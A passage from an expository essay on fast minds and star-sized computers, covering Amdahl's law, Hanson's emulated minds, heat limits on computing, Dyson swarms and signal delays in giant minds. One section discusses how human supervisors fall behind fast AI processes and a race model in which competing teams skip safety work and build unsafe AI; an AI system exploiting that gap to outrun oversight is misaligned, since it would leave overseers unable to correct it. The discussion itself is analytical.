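| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 909 | 9,901 |

When s is very large, the gain comes close to 1/(1 − p) and more speed hardly helps. A project gains half of a million-fold speed-up only if the slow work takes up no more than a millionth of the original time, which is about five minutes in a ten-year project.

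The formula assumes a fixed set of tasks done in sequence. A much faster thinker would probably plan the project differently, and most replies to Kelly depend on this.

### Ways to shorten the waiting

One reply is that a fast mind would need fewer experiments. If better planning removed three-quarters of the experimental work in the ten-year project, the maximum gain would rise from ten to forty. The reduction could be much larger in an ideal case. A researcher who tests 1,000 possible explanations one at a time needs about 500 tests on average. With yes-or-no tests that each rule out half of the remaining explanations, the researcher would need only ten, though real experiments rarely divide the possibilities so evenly. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) makes this case for current AI, arguing that it can improve the design of the next experiment by comparing past results with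 proposed hypotheses on a scale that no individual could match.

A team at Imperial College London, led by the microbiologist José Penadés, spent most of a decade finding out how one group of superbugs passes on its resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, Penadés described the problem to Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist system. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, with the team's unpublished answer ranked first. Having that idea at the start would have saved the team years, but Penadés knew the first answer was right because his laboratory had already done the work.

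Simulation can also replace many experiments once someone has shown that it is accurate. Engineers understand the equations of airflow well enough to test many wing shapes on computers and build only a few, but nobody has equations that good for a whole human body.

A fast mind could also run experiments side by side. Suppose a project needs ten yes-or-no experiments, each lasting a month, and the design of each depends on the result before it. A mind with plenty of time to plan could prepare an experiment for every possible sequence of results, 1,023 in all, and run them together. The project would then take one month instead of ten, but would need about a hundred times as many experiments. This doesn't shorten any single experiment, and it doesn't work if a later experiment needs materials that an earlier one produces.

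Smaller machines would let a fast mind get physical work done sooner. A short mechanical part can move back and forth more often than a long one, so tiny factories could build things much faster than large ones. The humans in Yudkowsky's story want nanomachines for this reason, so that they can "finally begin to do things at a reasonable speed". Nanomachines would speed up manufacturing and some laboratory work, but not a patient's response to a drug.

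Present-day AI gives some idea of what a fast mind would gain, since it speeds up some stages of research much more than others. In mathematics, which needs no laboratory, AI has solved open problems, and a computer can check a proof against formal rules. But someone has to build a predicted protein and test it in a living system, as Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

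Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would make their work about 1.2 times faster. About 44 per cent said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments, and 41 per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. These figures are self-reported, and Hall notes that online recruitment may have attracted frequent AI users. Still, the pattern matches Amdahl's law. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes how scientists with more ideas than they can test must decide which ones deserve laboratory time.

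### Cost, size and distance in Hanson's *The Age of Em*

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) works out how a society of fast minds might live in a slow world. Hanson assumes that emulations, or "ems", are cheap to make and compete for work. A kilo-em runs at 1,000 times human speed, and a milli-em runs at one-thousandth of human speed.

Hanson expects the cost of running an em, or emulated human brain, to be roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to at least a million times human speed. The top of that range would require cheap enough energy and cooling, according to the abstract of his chapter *Scales*. A kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, therefore costs about as much as 1,000 ems at human speed and does the same total amount of thinking. An employer gains from the kilo-em only if the work must be done step by step or an earlier result is worth more.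 Hanson expects managers and programmers to be among the fast ems and thinks kilo-ems would be typical.

A small body also suits a fast mind. Human limbs naturally swing back and forth in a fraction of a second, and human reaction times match this because reacting faster would rarely be worth it, according to a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias. Smaller limbs swing faster, so Hanson gives a kilo-em a body about a millimetre tall. At that size, gravity would seem weaker and the wind stronger. In a human-sized body, a kilo-em would experience a one-second step as lasting nearly 17 minutes.

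Speed also shrinks the distance over which conversation feels immediate. Ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality if signals go out and back within their reaction time. For a reaction time of τ in subjective seconds, a speed-up of s and signals at the speed of light c, the greatest distance is

d = cτ / 2s.

With τ at a tenth of a second, this gives Hanson's figure of 15 kilometres for a kilo-em. The other rows in the table are his figures scaled in proportion.

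| Speed-up | Running cost | Reaction time (outside) | Body height | Conversation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 seconds | 1.7 metres | 15,000 km |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 milliseconds | 1.7 millimetres | 15 km |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 microseconds | 1.7 micrometres | 15 metres |

A million-fold speed-up (last row) would be awkward, because the body would be about the size of a bacterium and its brain would have to be elsewhere, within 15 metres.

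The engineer Keith Henson, in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, worried that even the Earth would be too big for minds this fast. A signal takes 2/15 of a second to travel round the planet, which would feel like 37 hours to a mind running a million times faster than ours. He asked how much delay a society could stand before it broke into smaller units. Hanson replied in *Henson On Ems* that few ems could afford to run so fast, and that cultures held together in the past when messages took weeks. His second point is more convincing for culture than for teamwork, since people who work closely together need quick replies. Hanson expects ems who talk often to settle on a few common speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below it, and a slow em could borrow faster hardware for a conversation.

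Hanson also thinks speed alone would do little for economic growth. In his scenario the economy doubles every few weeks, mainly because factories can make new workers as quickly as they make new machines. He bases the estimate partly on how long factories take to duplicate their own mass. To a kilo-em, a doubling time of three weeks would feel like 57 years, so growth would seem slower than people are used to now.

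Running an em more slowly saves money only up to a point, because even a very slow em takes up memory. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports Hanson's estimate that the slowest ems would run at between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁶ of human speed, with a middle figure of 10⁻¹⁰. An em that had run at the middle speed since the Big Bang would have experienced less than a year and a half. Hanson expects some retired ems to choose slow lives because they are cheap, despite the risk that the civilisation around them might not last.

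### When rivals and supervisors are slower

A tenfold gain would be very large by historical standards, though far smaller than a million-fold speed-up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They illustrate this by imagining the last hundred years of developments squeezed into ten. At that rate, the six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test would shrink to eight months, while governments would still deliberate at a human pace. Kelly's objection doesn't rule this out, since a tenfold gain is possible even if a tenth of the work never speeds up.

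Being faster than a rival can be an advantage even when total progress hardly changes. In his paper on time compression, Sandberg gives the example of share trading, where delays fell from seconds around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010. A trader who is one millisecond ahead gets a better place in the queue, and estimates of the value of that lead range from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. If the fastest firm takes most of the profit, each firm has a reason to pay for more speed than the work itself requires.

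Sandberg also describes Bostrom's argument that the value of a discovery lies in having the solution earlier than it would otherwise have come. If a competitor would have found the same drug a week later, patients get it a week sooner, but the company that finds it first may get the whole market. In other cases speed matters only up to a threshold. An airbag's controller has to decide whether to inflate the bag within 15 to 30 milliseconds of a crash. A slower controller is useless, and engineers have mostly used later gains in speed to make the decision more sophisticated.

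Fast decisions can also be poor ones, because a fast mind has less information to act on at each moment. A camera that takes pictures a million times as often collects a millionth as much light in each one, so random noise can obscure the image. Machines are also slow to respond. A processor running at f cycles a second waits 2Lf/v cycles for a command to cross a machine of length L at speed v and a signal to return at the same speed. (Sandberg prints this as 2L/vf, which would wrongly give a faster processor a shorter wait.) If the machine is a one-metre steel arm that carries signals at the speed of sound, about 5,000 metres a second, a gigahertz processor waits 400,000 cycles. Traders sometimes act before checking information, as in 2013, when oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War of 40 years earlier.

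Human supervision is harder still. A controller has to react faster than the thing it controls. For example, a sailor who corrects the rudder too late makes the boat swing from side to side. While a supervisor spends ten minutes reading a report, a kilo-em can do another week of work, and a million-fold mind another 19 years. Sandberg calls a difference in speed between a process and its controllers a "cybernetic gap". He calls the difference in speed between computation and human life an "ethical gap", which makes it hard for people to decide what the process should aim for.

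Control can fail even if every part works, because many fast parts may interact in ways nobody planned. Stock exchanges use automatic circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. These react quickly enough, but they catch only the problems their designers described in advance. Regulators can also impose delays on trading, which slow everyone down equally.

Slowing down is much harder for one competitor acting alone. Human approval stays slow, so by Amdahl's law, if it takes up a tenth of a project's original time, the whole project can become at most ten times faster. A rival that skips approval avoids that limit. Sandberg cites a model of several teams racing to build the first transformative AI, in which safety work slows a team down. In the model, the teams tend to build unsafe AI, and the danger grows when they know how far the others have got.

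## Energy and waste heat in star-sized computers

A computer needs more energy to run faster, and every joule it uses ends up as heat. Heat therefore limits how much a machine can compute and how large it can grow. A civilisation that surrounds its star has a vast supply of energy, but it must also shed all the energy it uses as waste heat.

### The least heat that erasing a bit can release

The physicist Rolf Landauer of IBM found in 1961 that erasing information always releases some heat. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. Entropy measures how many states a system might be in. For N equally likely states it is k ln N, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, and an erased bit has none. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k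 ln 2. Heat Q released at temperature T adds entropy Q/T, which gives a minimum of

Q = kT ln 2.

The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at a room temperature of 300 K. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space, it is a hundredth of that. The human brain uses about 20 watts, which at the room-temperature limit would be enough to erase some 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, far more than the roughly 10¹⁴ signals that cross its synapses in that time.

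The minimum energy a computer needs to erase a bit depends on the temperature at which heat finally leaves the machine, so refrigeration can't reduce it. A machine that erases bits at 3 K but releases its heat at 300 K saves 99 per cent of the energy for the erasure itself, but it needs at least that much energy to pump the heat up to 300 K.

Erasing a bit releases a tiny amount of heat, but a fast, dense computer erases a great many bits. Sandberg considered a molecular computer with 10¹² bits in each cubic centimetre, each switching 10¹⁵ times a second. If every switch erased a bit at room temperature, each cubic centimetre would give off 2.8 million watts of heat and vaporise.

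### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit, a minimum amount of waste heat, applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A circuit that replaces a and b with a and a + b loses no information, because subtracting a from a + b recovers b. Reversible computing uses only steps that can be run backwards like this, so in principle it can avoid this minimum heat.

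Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be made reversible. The machine runs the program forwards, keeping every intermediate result, copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the program backwards to return everything else to its starting state. Suppose a program produces a million intermediate bits and a 100-bit answer. An ordinary computer erases the million bits, while Bennett's uses up only 100 blank bits but needs more memory and about twice the time.

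Preparing blank memory also takes energy, because a bit in an unknown state must be erased before it can store anything. A mind that keeps learning with a fixed amount of memory must erase an old bit for each new one. Observing the outside world uses up memory too, and Sandberg points out that the machine can't undo those records by running backwards, because the world doesn't run backwards with it.

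Correcting errors also uses energy, because it erases information. If a machine keeps three copies of each bit and one copy of a 0 flips, the machine corrects 001, 010 or 100 to 000, which turns three possible states into one. Sandberg estimates that the chance of heat causing such an error is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the energy barrier between 0 and 1. For a barrier of 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about the strength of a molecular bond, this factor is 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at 300 K and 7 × 10⁻⁴ at 1,000 K. A higher barrier makes errors rarer without increasing the energy needed to correct each one, so a cold, well-built machine might use very little energy on correction. Cosmic rays and faulty designs would still cause some errors.

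### Why heat limits size

A sphere of computing material produces heat throughout its volume but can radiate it only from its surface. If each cubic metre gives off P watts, a sphere of radius R produces (4/3)πR³P in total. Its surface, at temperature T, radiates 4πR²σT⁴, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴. Setting the two equal gives the largest radius that can stay at T without pumps or radiators:

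R = 3σT⁴/P.

In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg set the temperature at 3,600 K, where he expected molecular matter to melt. At a power density like a chip's, 100 watts per cubic centimetre, the computer's radius could then be at most 29 centimetres. At the brain's power density, about 14,000 watts per cubic metre, the limit is 2 kilometres.

Even these sizes are generous, because they assume a temperature of 3,600 K. At that temperature, the error factor for a molecular bond is about 0.13, so stored bits would flip constantly, and Sandberg noted in his 1999 paper that molecular gears might fail at 600 to 1,000 K. The radius depends on the fourth power of the temperature, so dropping to 1,000 K reduces the brain-like sphere's radius from 2 kilometres to 12 metres. At room temperature, the radius would be about 10 centimetres, not much more than that of an actual brain.

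Slowing the machine down lets it do far more computation in total. Moving parts and electric currents waste less energy per step when they change slowly, much as a spoon meets less resistance when it moves slowly through honey. In Sandberg's model, the heat from each cubic metre falls with the square of the speed. Halving the speed cuts this heat to a quarter, so the radius can be four times larger and the volume 64 times larger. The whole machine then does 32 times as much computation, even though each part does half as much.

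Sandberg's own example is a computer made of quantum dots, tiny traps for single electrons. Running at full speed, it could have a radius of up to 470 metres. At 3 per cent of full speed, the limit rises to 470 kilometres, the size of the dwarf planet Ceres. The larger machine performs about 30 million times as many operations a second but contains a billion times as much material, so each kilogram performs only a thirtieth as many. Any minds running on it would also think at 3 per cent of full speed.

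Pumps can carry heat out to large radiators, but the pipes take up room. By Sandberg's equation, a sphere one kilometre in radius running at full speed has about 0.5 per cent of its volume left for computing (he prints 0.1 per cent, apparently because he multiplied instead of dividing). At 3 per cent of full speed, it has 86 per cent. He concluded that asteroid-sized computers would be much easier to build than planet-sized ones, which would have to use reversible computing or consist mostly of storage. His 1999 design for a Jupiter brain, a nearly solid diamond-like sphere 9,000 kilometres in radius, therefore consists mainly of reversible circuits and memory. A surrounding shield carries the radiators.

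A hotter planet-sized computer can do more computing with the same amount of material, but each erasure takes more energy. For a sphere with a radius of 6,000 kilometres at 3,600 K, the formula allows about 5 watts per cubic metre, enough for 1.4 × 10²⁰ erasures a second in that volume. (The figures in Sandberg's post are 2.3 times too high, apparently because he used the base-10 logarithm of 2.) At 3 K, even with no background radiation to warm it, the same sphere could make nearly two billion times fewer erasures a second, though each would take only 1/1,200 as much energy.

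### Bradbury's nested shells

Bradbury was right that a Jupiter brain would melt if it ran on a star's full power. To radiate the Sun's output, Jupiter's surface would have to be about 18,000 K, three times as hot as the Sun's. He added that even a cooler solid planet would waste most of its energy pumping coolant through its interior.

In Bradbury's Matrioshka brain, starlight powers the innermost shell, and the waste heat passes outwards through larger, cooler ones. Each layer uses materials suited to its temperature, so the design can use the whole mix of elements in a planetary system. Most messages travel inwards, where distances are shorter. Bradbury thought a single shell might use about 30 per cent of the star's energy, and nested shells 80 to 90 per cent.

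Bradbury's estimate of the Matrioshka brain's capacity for thought, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ times that of humanity, is surprisingly low given the energy available. On Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second per person, six billion people perform 6 × 10²³ operations a second, so the brain would perform between 6 × 10³⁸ and 6 × 10³⁹. At 300 K, the Sun's output could power about 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a second at the Landauer limit. Bradbury was evidently picturing computers that use tens of millions of times more energy per operation than that limit requires. He also offered the design more tentatively than its reputation suggests. In December 1999 he described his paper on it as "a collection of notes" and agreed that making the brain larger brings diminishing returns.

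Bradbury presented the idea at a 1999 conference on extraterrestrial life because he expected advanced aliens to have built such machines already. If so, a typical old civilisation would be a star-sized mind with an outermost layer far colder than Dyson's habitats. Astronomers would then do better to look for a faint far-infrared glow than for radio messages. This conclusion depends on civilisations continuing to want more computation, which doesn't follow from thermodynamics.

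### What nesting adds

Wright tested the nested design by following entropy as well as energy. A long-lived sphere radiates as much energy as it absorbs, so a star's output L passes through every shell undiminished, but at a lower temperature each time. Radiation at temperature T carries entropy at a rate of (4/3)L/T. (The 4/3, instead of 1, comes from the pressure of light.) Starlight brings in little entropy because the star is hot, and the sphere's infrared glow takes away much more because the sphere is cool. The difference is the entropy that the computers can create by erasing bits, at k ln 2 each, so

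erasures per second = (4L / 3k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T*),

where T* is the temperature of the star and T that of the sphere.

If the builders add a hotter shell at temperature T₁ inside the first, the inner shell's erasures are proportional to 1/T₁ − 1/T* and the outer shell's to 1/T − 1/T₁. The T₁ terms cancel in the sum, so the total is exactly what the outer shell could do alone. The extra shell only moves some of the computing closer to the star.

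The calculation assumes ideal engines. Wright supports this assumption with an existence proof of the kind Dyson favoured, based on optical circulators, which send light onwards without letting it return the way it came. With less efficient engines, an inner shell reduces the total.

Nesting can help if the computers work far above the Landauer limit, as Bradbury's seem to, and each operation uses the same energy at any temperature. The number of operations then depends on how much work the shells extract. Energy can do work more than once on its way out, because each shell turns its work back into heat, which the next shell partly reuses. Wright's five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K would together extract about 3.6 times the star's output in work, and infinitely many shells over the same temperature range would extract 5.4 times. A single shell near the Earth's distance extracts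 about 95 per cent of the star's output, so nesting increases the work extracted less than sixfold. Most of the material would go into the coldest shell, which at 10 K would need over two million times as much as a shell at the Earth's distance.

### Saving material or saving energy

Wright found that the best place for a small amount of material is very close to the star. A solar panel at half the distance receives four times as much light, which more than makes up for its lower efficiency. For a single satellite that does ordinary work, the ideal distance is about 1.6 times the star's radius. Anything there would melt, so the builders would go as close as their materials allowed.

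Once a sphere captures most of the starlight, more material can only make it larger and colder. The material needed grows with the square of the sphere's radius, but the rate at which it can erase bits grows only with the square root of the radius, so doubling the material increases the computing by about a fifth. If material takes any effort to collect, builders would soon stop adding more.

Sandberg had reached nearly the opposite answer in 1999, when he asked how large a shell should be to erase the most bits with the Sun's whole output. In his model, a colder shell uses less energy for each erasure but gets less useful work from its energy, because it is closer in temperature to the 3 K background. A shell erases the most bits at 6 K, twice the background temperature. It would lie 629 light-hours from the Sun, about 4,500 times as far as the Earth.

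Sandberg states that this shell could erase 1.2 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. That can't be right, because even all the Sun's power, at the minimum energy needed per bit at 3 K, would erase only 1.4 × 10⁴⁹. His own formulas, with half the power usable and a temperature of 6 K, give about 3.5 × 10⁴⁸. Wright's method gives a somewhat higher figure and no optimum at 6 K, because larger shells keep doing slightly better until the background radiation leaves almost nothing to gain.

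The table applies Wright's method to complete shells around the Sun, and the last row allows for the background. Every shell receives the same amount of sunlight, so those that perform more erasures per second also use energy more efficiently.

| Shell temperature | Distance (Earth's = 1) | Erasures per second | Material needed (relative) | Erasures per unit of material (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
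| 1,000 K | 0.16 | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 0.024 | 15 |
| 394 K | 1 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1 | 1 |
| 100 K | 15.5 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 240 | 0.02 |
| 6 K | 4,500 | 8 × 10⁴⁸ | 20 million | 0.000003 |

Expanding a shell from the Earth's distance to the size of Sandberg's 6 K shell multiplies the computing by about 65 and the material by 20 million. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance would take roughly the mass of the Earth. At the same thickness, the 6 K shell would weigh as much as 60 Suns. Sandberg called it far too large to be practical because of the material and the signal delays. He suggested that real shells would either use most of their energy for cooling or beam it to computers elsewhere.

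The two papers favour different designs because they treat different resources as scarce. Sandberg's optimum assumes that the star's energy is fixed and material is unlimited, while Wright's small, hot spheres suit builders who are short of material. Thermodynamics determines the trade-offs of each design, but a civilisation's choice would depend on its resources and how long it is willing to wait for results.

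### Keeping a swarm in order

These calculations treat the swarm as a smooth shell, but its satellites can collide. Lacki (2025) calculates in *Ground to Dust* that if the satellites follow random orbits and together cover the whole sky as seen from the star, each can expect a collision within about 1/(2π) of an orbital period. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, that is 0.16 years, or about two months.

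The swarm would be destroyed much sooner. With so many satellites, some would collide almost at once, at around 30 kilometres a second. Each collision would throw out fragments fast enough to destroy other satellites, and in Lacki's simulations this chain reaction takes about two days. Collisions happen sooner in smaller, hotter swarms. The average time before a collision is under four days at 1,000 K, where an orbit takes 22 days, compared with nearly 50,000 years at 6 K.

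Sensible builders would use ordered orbits rather than random ones. Lacki's most durable arrangement places the satellites in circular belts, each slightly farther out and more tilted than the last, so that no two belts cross. Without upkeep, this order would break down. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's gravity would stretch steeply tilted circular orbits into long ellipses and back over about 150,000 years, and the stretched orbits would cross others. Sunlight also pushes satellites of different shapes by different amounts. A swarm of inhabited stations would be heavy enough to disrupt itself within a few thousand years. Lacki expects most abandoned swarms to be gone within a few million years, a short time in the life of a star like the Sun.

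Satellites can avoid crossing orbits by not orbiting at all. Lacki (2026), in *Dust to Dust*, credits the engineer Colin McInnes with a design in which very light satellites float above the star on the pressure of its light. This needs a fine balance, which damage to a reflector or a change in its angle could upset. Lacki's earlier paper estimates that the Sun's gradual brightening would also upset this balance and, within about 100,000 years, blow away a swarm held up entirely by light.

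A maintained swarm is still possible. The satellites could steer by reflecting sunlight, which provides enough thrust to correct their orbits if they do it continuously. They could also catch each other with tethers as they pass and swing apart on safer paths. Over millions of years the repair machines would need to replace themselves, and some material would still escape as fine dust. A civilisation might even remove the planets that disturb its swarm. Breaking the Earth apart would take a few days of the Sun's energy output, and ejecting Jupiter would take decades of it. Dyson's existence proof showed that a civilisation could build a swarm, and Lacki adds that the civilisation must then maintain it.

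### Looking for the heat

Warm dust around stars and distant galaxies glows in the infrared much as a Dyson sphere would, so an infrared glow alone is weak evidence of one. The Earth's atmosphere absorbs and emits at these wavelengths, so searches have relied on three all-sky survey satellites, IRAS, AKARI and WISE. Centauri Dreams' *Searching for Dyson Spheres* (2008) described the physicist Richard Carrigan's search of the IRAS data, which had produced seventeen candidates. Only four of these, all probable red giants, held up well.

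WISE allowed much larger searches. In 2015 Roger Griffith, Wright and colleagues examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none that gave off more than 85 per cent of its starlight as mid-infrared waste heat, as a fully developed Type III civilisation might. In 2022 Matías Suazo and colleagues at Project Hephaistos, a search based at Uppsala University, reported that fewer than one in 50,000 stars within about 330 light years could have a 300 K sphere blocking 90 per cent of the star's light.

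These limits apply only to warm spheres. WISE observed at wavelengths up to 22 microns, so the ten-micron glow of a 300 K sphere is within its range. Sandberg's 6 K shell would glow most strongly at nearly half a millimetre, and WISE would have missed it, along with the outer layers of a very cold Matrioshka brain. If builders economise on material, as Wright expects, their spheres should be warm enough for these surveys to detect.

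Suazo's team then searched about five million stars for partial spheres and in 2024 published seven candidates, all red dwarfs with more infrared than the team could easily explain. Within weeks, Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion found radio sources close to three of them. Red dwarfs rarely emit such strong radio waves, so the astronomers suggested that the waves came from dusty galaxies far behind the stars, which also added infrared light. Sharper radio images in 2025 supported this for one of the three, showing a compact source typical of a galaxy with a feeding black hole at its centre. Background galaxies may also explain the other four candidates, since even a rare chance alignment should occur several times among five million stars.

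## Size, signal delay and whether a giant mind stays one mind

A swarm of computers around a star would have plenty of energy, but its parts would be far apart. No message can travel faster than light, so a signal needs nearly 17 minutes to cross a swarm as wide as the Earth's orbit. The faster the hardware runs, the longer that wait would seem to a mind running on it. A large enough computer might therefore hold not one giant mind but many minds that send each other messages.

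### The delay ratio

Sandberg compares systems by their delay ratio, S, the number of processing cycles that pass while a signal crosses the system:

S = length / (signal speed × cycle time).

He takes a human brain to be 0.1 metres long, with nerve signals that travel at 100 metres a second and a cycle of one millisecond. A signal then crosses the brain in one millisecond, so S, the ratio of crossing time to cycle time, is about 1. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, he uses a wider range of delays and a cycle of ten milliseconds, and gets an S between 0.1 and 10. On either estimate, a signal between two parts of the brain takes no more than about ten cycles.

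The ratio depends heavily on what counts as a cycle. Sandberg's S of about 3 for the internet of 1999 implies a cycle of about a millisecond. If a cycle were a nanosecond processor cycle, S would be about three million. Whether a high S matters may also depend on the task, since live video tolerates much less delay than email.

If the parts do need to stay synchronised, the speed of light limits how large a system can be at a given cycle speed. At an S of 1, a machine with nanosecond cycles can be about 30 centimetres across, and one with femtosecond cycles (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) about 0.3 micrometres. A computer the size of the Earth could complete only about 25 cycles a second, which is slower than an active neuron can fire. If each part must send a request and wait for a reply, the maximum width halves.

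Lloyd uses nearly the same ratio to measure how much a computer must work in parallel. His one-kilogram laptop is only ten centimetres across, but its bits flip so quickly that the ratio is about 10¹⁰. The ratio falls below 1 only if the kilogram collapses into a black hole. Any other computer running near the quantum limit will consist of many parts working separately, even if it fits on a desk.

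Slowing a machine down lets each synchronised group of parts grow, but it can make the machine less unified if the machine grows by more than the groups do. At 3 per cent of full speed, Sandberg's quantum-dot computer could be a thousand times wider, but each synchronised group could be only about 32 times wider. The computer would then contain about 32,000 times as many groups.

### How far a human-like mind could stretch

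Sandberg also asked how large a human-like software mind could be if its processors were infinitely fast and only signals took time. A person's mind acts as a whole over a tenth of a second or more. In a tenth of a second, light travels

0.1 s × 300,000 km/s = 30,000 km,

a little over twice the Earth's diameter. A mind spread out farther than that would have to think more slowly than a person to keep its parts in step.

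This limit shrinks in proportion to the speed-up, to 30 metres for a mind running a million times faster than a human. A human-like mind would have to run at one ten-thousandth of human speed to fill a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, which would be 300 million kilometres across. These widths allow only for one-way messages. If the parts need replies, the limit at human speed is 15,000 kilometres, the same as Hanson's conversation distance for ems.

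Only the parts that think together need to be this close. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) points out that one-way links to distant sensors and machinery don't slow a mind's internal responses, though they delay the information it receives and the actions it takes. A compact mind could therefore watch over a whole planetary system.

The astronomer Gregory Laughlin argues in the Nautilus article *Can a Living Creature Be as Big as a Galaxy?* that a mind much larger than a star wouldn't yet have had time to do anything. About two trillion signals could cross a human brain one after another in a lifetime, but by his count only about 10,000 could have crossed our galaxy since it formed. The usual figures for the galaxy, a width of 100,000 light years and an age of 13 billion years, give about 130,000, which is still far fewer than in a brain.

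Laughlin adds that two trillion crossings of a brain the size of the solar system would take longer than the universe has existed. That is true only if the brain's width is more than 400 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A brain as wide as Neptune's orbit would need about two billion years. A more serious weakness is that he counts only signals that cross the whole brain, although its parts could do a great deal of thinking between crossings.

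### Zeus, Uranos and Chronos

Sandberg ended his 1999 paper with three designs, all with signal delays far longer than their processing cycles. One of them, Zeus, is a diamond-like Jupiter brain with 1.8 times the Earth's mass. It is close to the maximum size for such a sphere, because he estimates that the pressure at the centre would break the chemical bonds if the radius exceeded about 9,760 kilometres. Halving the density would allow twice the radius and four times the mass, but signals would take twice as long to cross.

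Uranos is a Dyson swarm made from a planetary system's heavier elements. Chronos is a ball of quark matter, a hypothetical material denser than an atomic nucleus. Its builders make it by merging half the stars of a globular cluster (a dense ball of old stars).

| | Zeus | Uranos | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 9,000 km radius | 150 million km from its star | 100 km radius |
| Material | Diamond-like carbon | Heavier elements from planets | Quark matter |
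| Cycle time | 10⁻¹² s | 10⁻¹² s | About 10⁻²⁴ s |
| Delay ratio S | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Typical crossing time | 0.04 s | 660 s | 0.0003 s |
| Bit erasures a second | 2.6 × 10³² | 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ | 7 × 10⁵³ |

The erasure figure for Uranos is about four times too low. Sandberg assumes that the swarm turns 30 per cent of its star's light into useful power. For a star like the Sun, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ watts, but he gives 3 × 10²⁵. The corrected rate is about 3 × 10⁴⁶ erasures a second.

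Chronos has a much worse problem because it has the mass of 250,000 Suns. By Sandberg's own formula, a non-rotating body that heavy becomes a black hole if its radius is less than about 740,000 kilometres. He relies on rotation to prevent the collapse, but even with its surface moving at almost the speed of light, a ball as small as Chronos would have thousands of times less spin than it needs. To avoid collapse it would have to be larger than the Sun, and a signal would then take over two seconds to travel from its centre to its surface.

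Zeus is the easiest of the three to compare with a brain. Light takes 0.03 seconds to travel its radius, which is 3 × 10¹⁰ cycles of one picosecond each. If each cycle counted as a one-millisecond neural cycle, that delay would feel like 3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about a year.

That comparison probably exaggerates the wait. If an emulation needs a million consecutive steps per subjective second, as in the earlier estimates of speed-up, the wait in Zeus would feel like a little over eight hours. The typical wait in Uranos would still feel like 21 years. But a mind need not run as fast as its hardware allows. Zeus is 18,000 kilometres across, which is within the 30,000-kilometre limit, so a single mind thinking at human speed could fill it.

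### Why Zeus is mostly wiring

Sandberg divides the computing material of Zeus into nodes 0.3 millimetres wide. Light covers that distance in a picosecond, so S is 1 inside each node. If every node had a direct link to every other, the number of links would grow with the square of the number of nodes. He instead assumes a "small-world" network, in which each node has about 100 links. Nearly all of them go to neighbouring nodes, but one in a hundred is long, and these long links are enough to connect any two nodes through a short chain.

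Even these few long links take up most of the space. Each is about 12,000 kilometres long, the average distance between two points on the surface. With a cross-section of 10⁻¹⁴ square metres, it has a volume of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ cubic metres. Two nodes share each link, so there is half a long link for every node, and that half takes up about 2,200 times the node's volume.

All the nodes therefore fit in a layer 1,350 metres thick, and links fill the other 99.95 per cent of the sphere. Sandberg puts the nodes on the outside, like the cortex of a brain, because this uses space best and keeps the heat-producing parts near the radiators.

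Making Zeus larger wouldn't make this layer thicker. The links would get longer and each node would need more room for them, so the number of nodes would grow only with the surface area. The estimate may also be too high, because the links are narrower than a wavelength of visible light.

Sandberg gives Zeus 5 × 10³⁷ nodes, but a layer of this thickness has room for only about 5 × 10²⁸, a billion times fewer. At one operation per picosecond, this smaller number of nodes would perform 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Zeus can shed only enough heat to erase about one bit per 200 million operations, so almost all of its computing must be reversible.

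### Layers that think at different rates

Sandberg suggests that a giant mind could cope with long delays by dividing its work the way a brain does. People pull a hand away from a hot stove before they feel any pain, because a short nerve pathway through the spine handles the reflex. In his account, fast low-level systems do most of the brain's work, and slower systems, each made up of many fast ones, act when needed. People often feel that they consciously started actions that lower levels began several hundred milliseconds earlier. The conscious mind also feels unified despite the delays inside it.

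He conjectures that a mind with more levels could grow much larger without losing its unity. If each level is a thousand times wider and slower than the one below, with an S of 1 throughout, groups with picosecond cycles would be 0.3 millimetres wide. Those with nanosecond cycles would be 30 centimetres wide, those with microsecond cycles 300 metres and those with millisecond cycles 300 kilometres. Zeus as a whole would form a fifth level and complete about 17 cycles a second.

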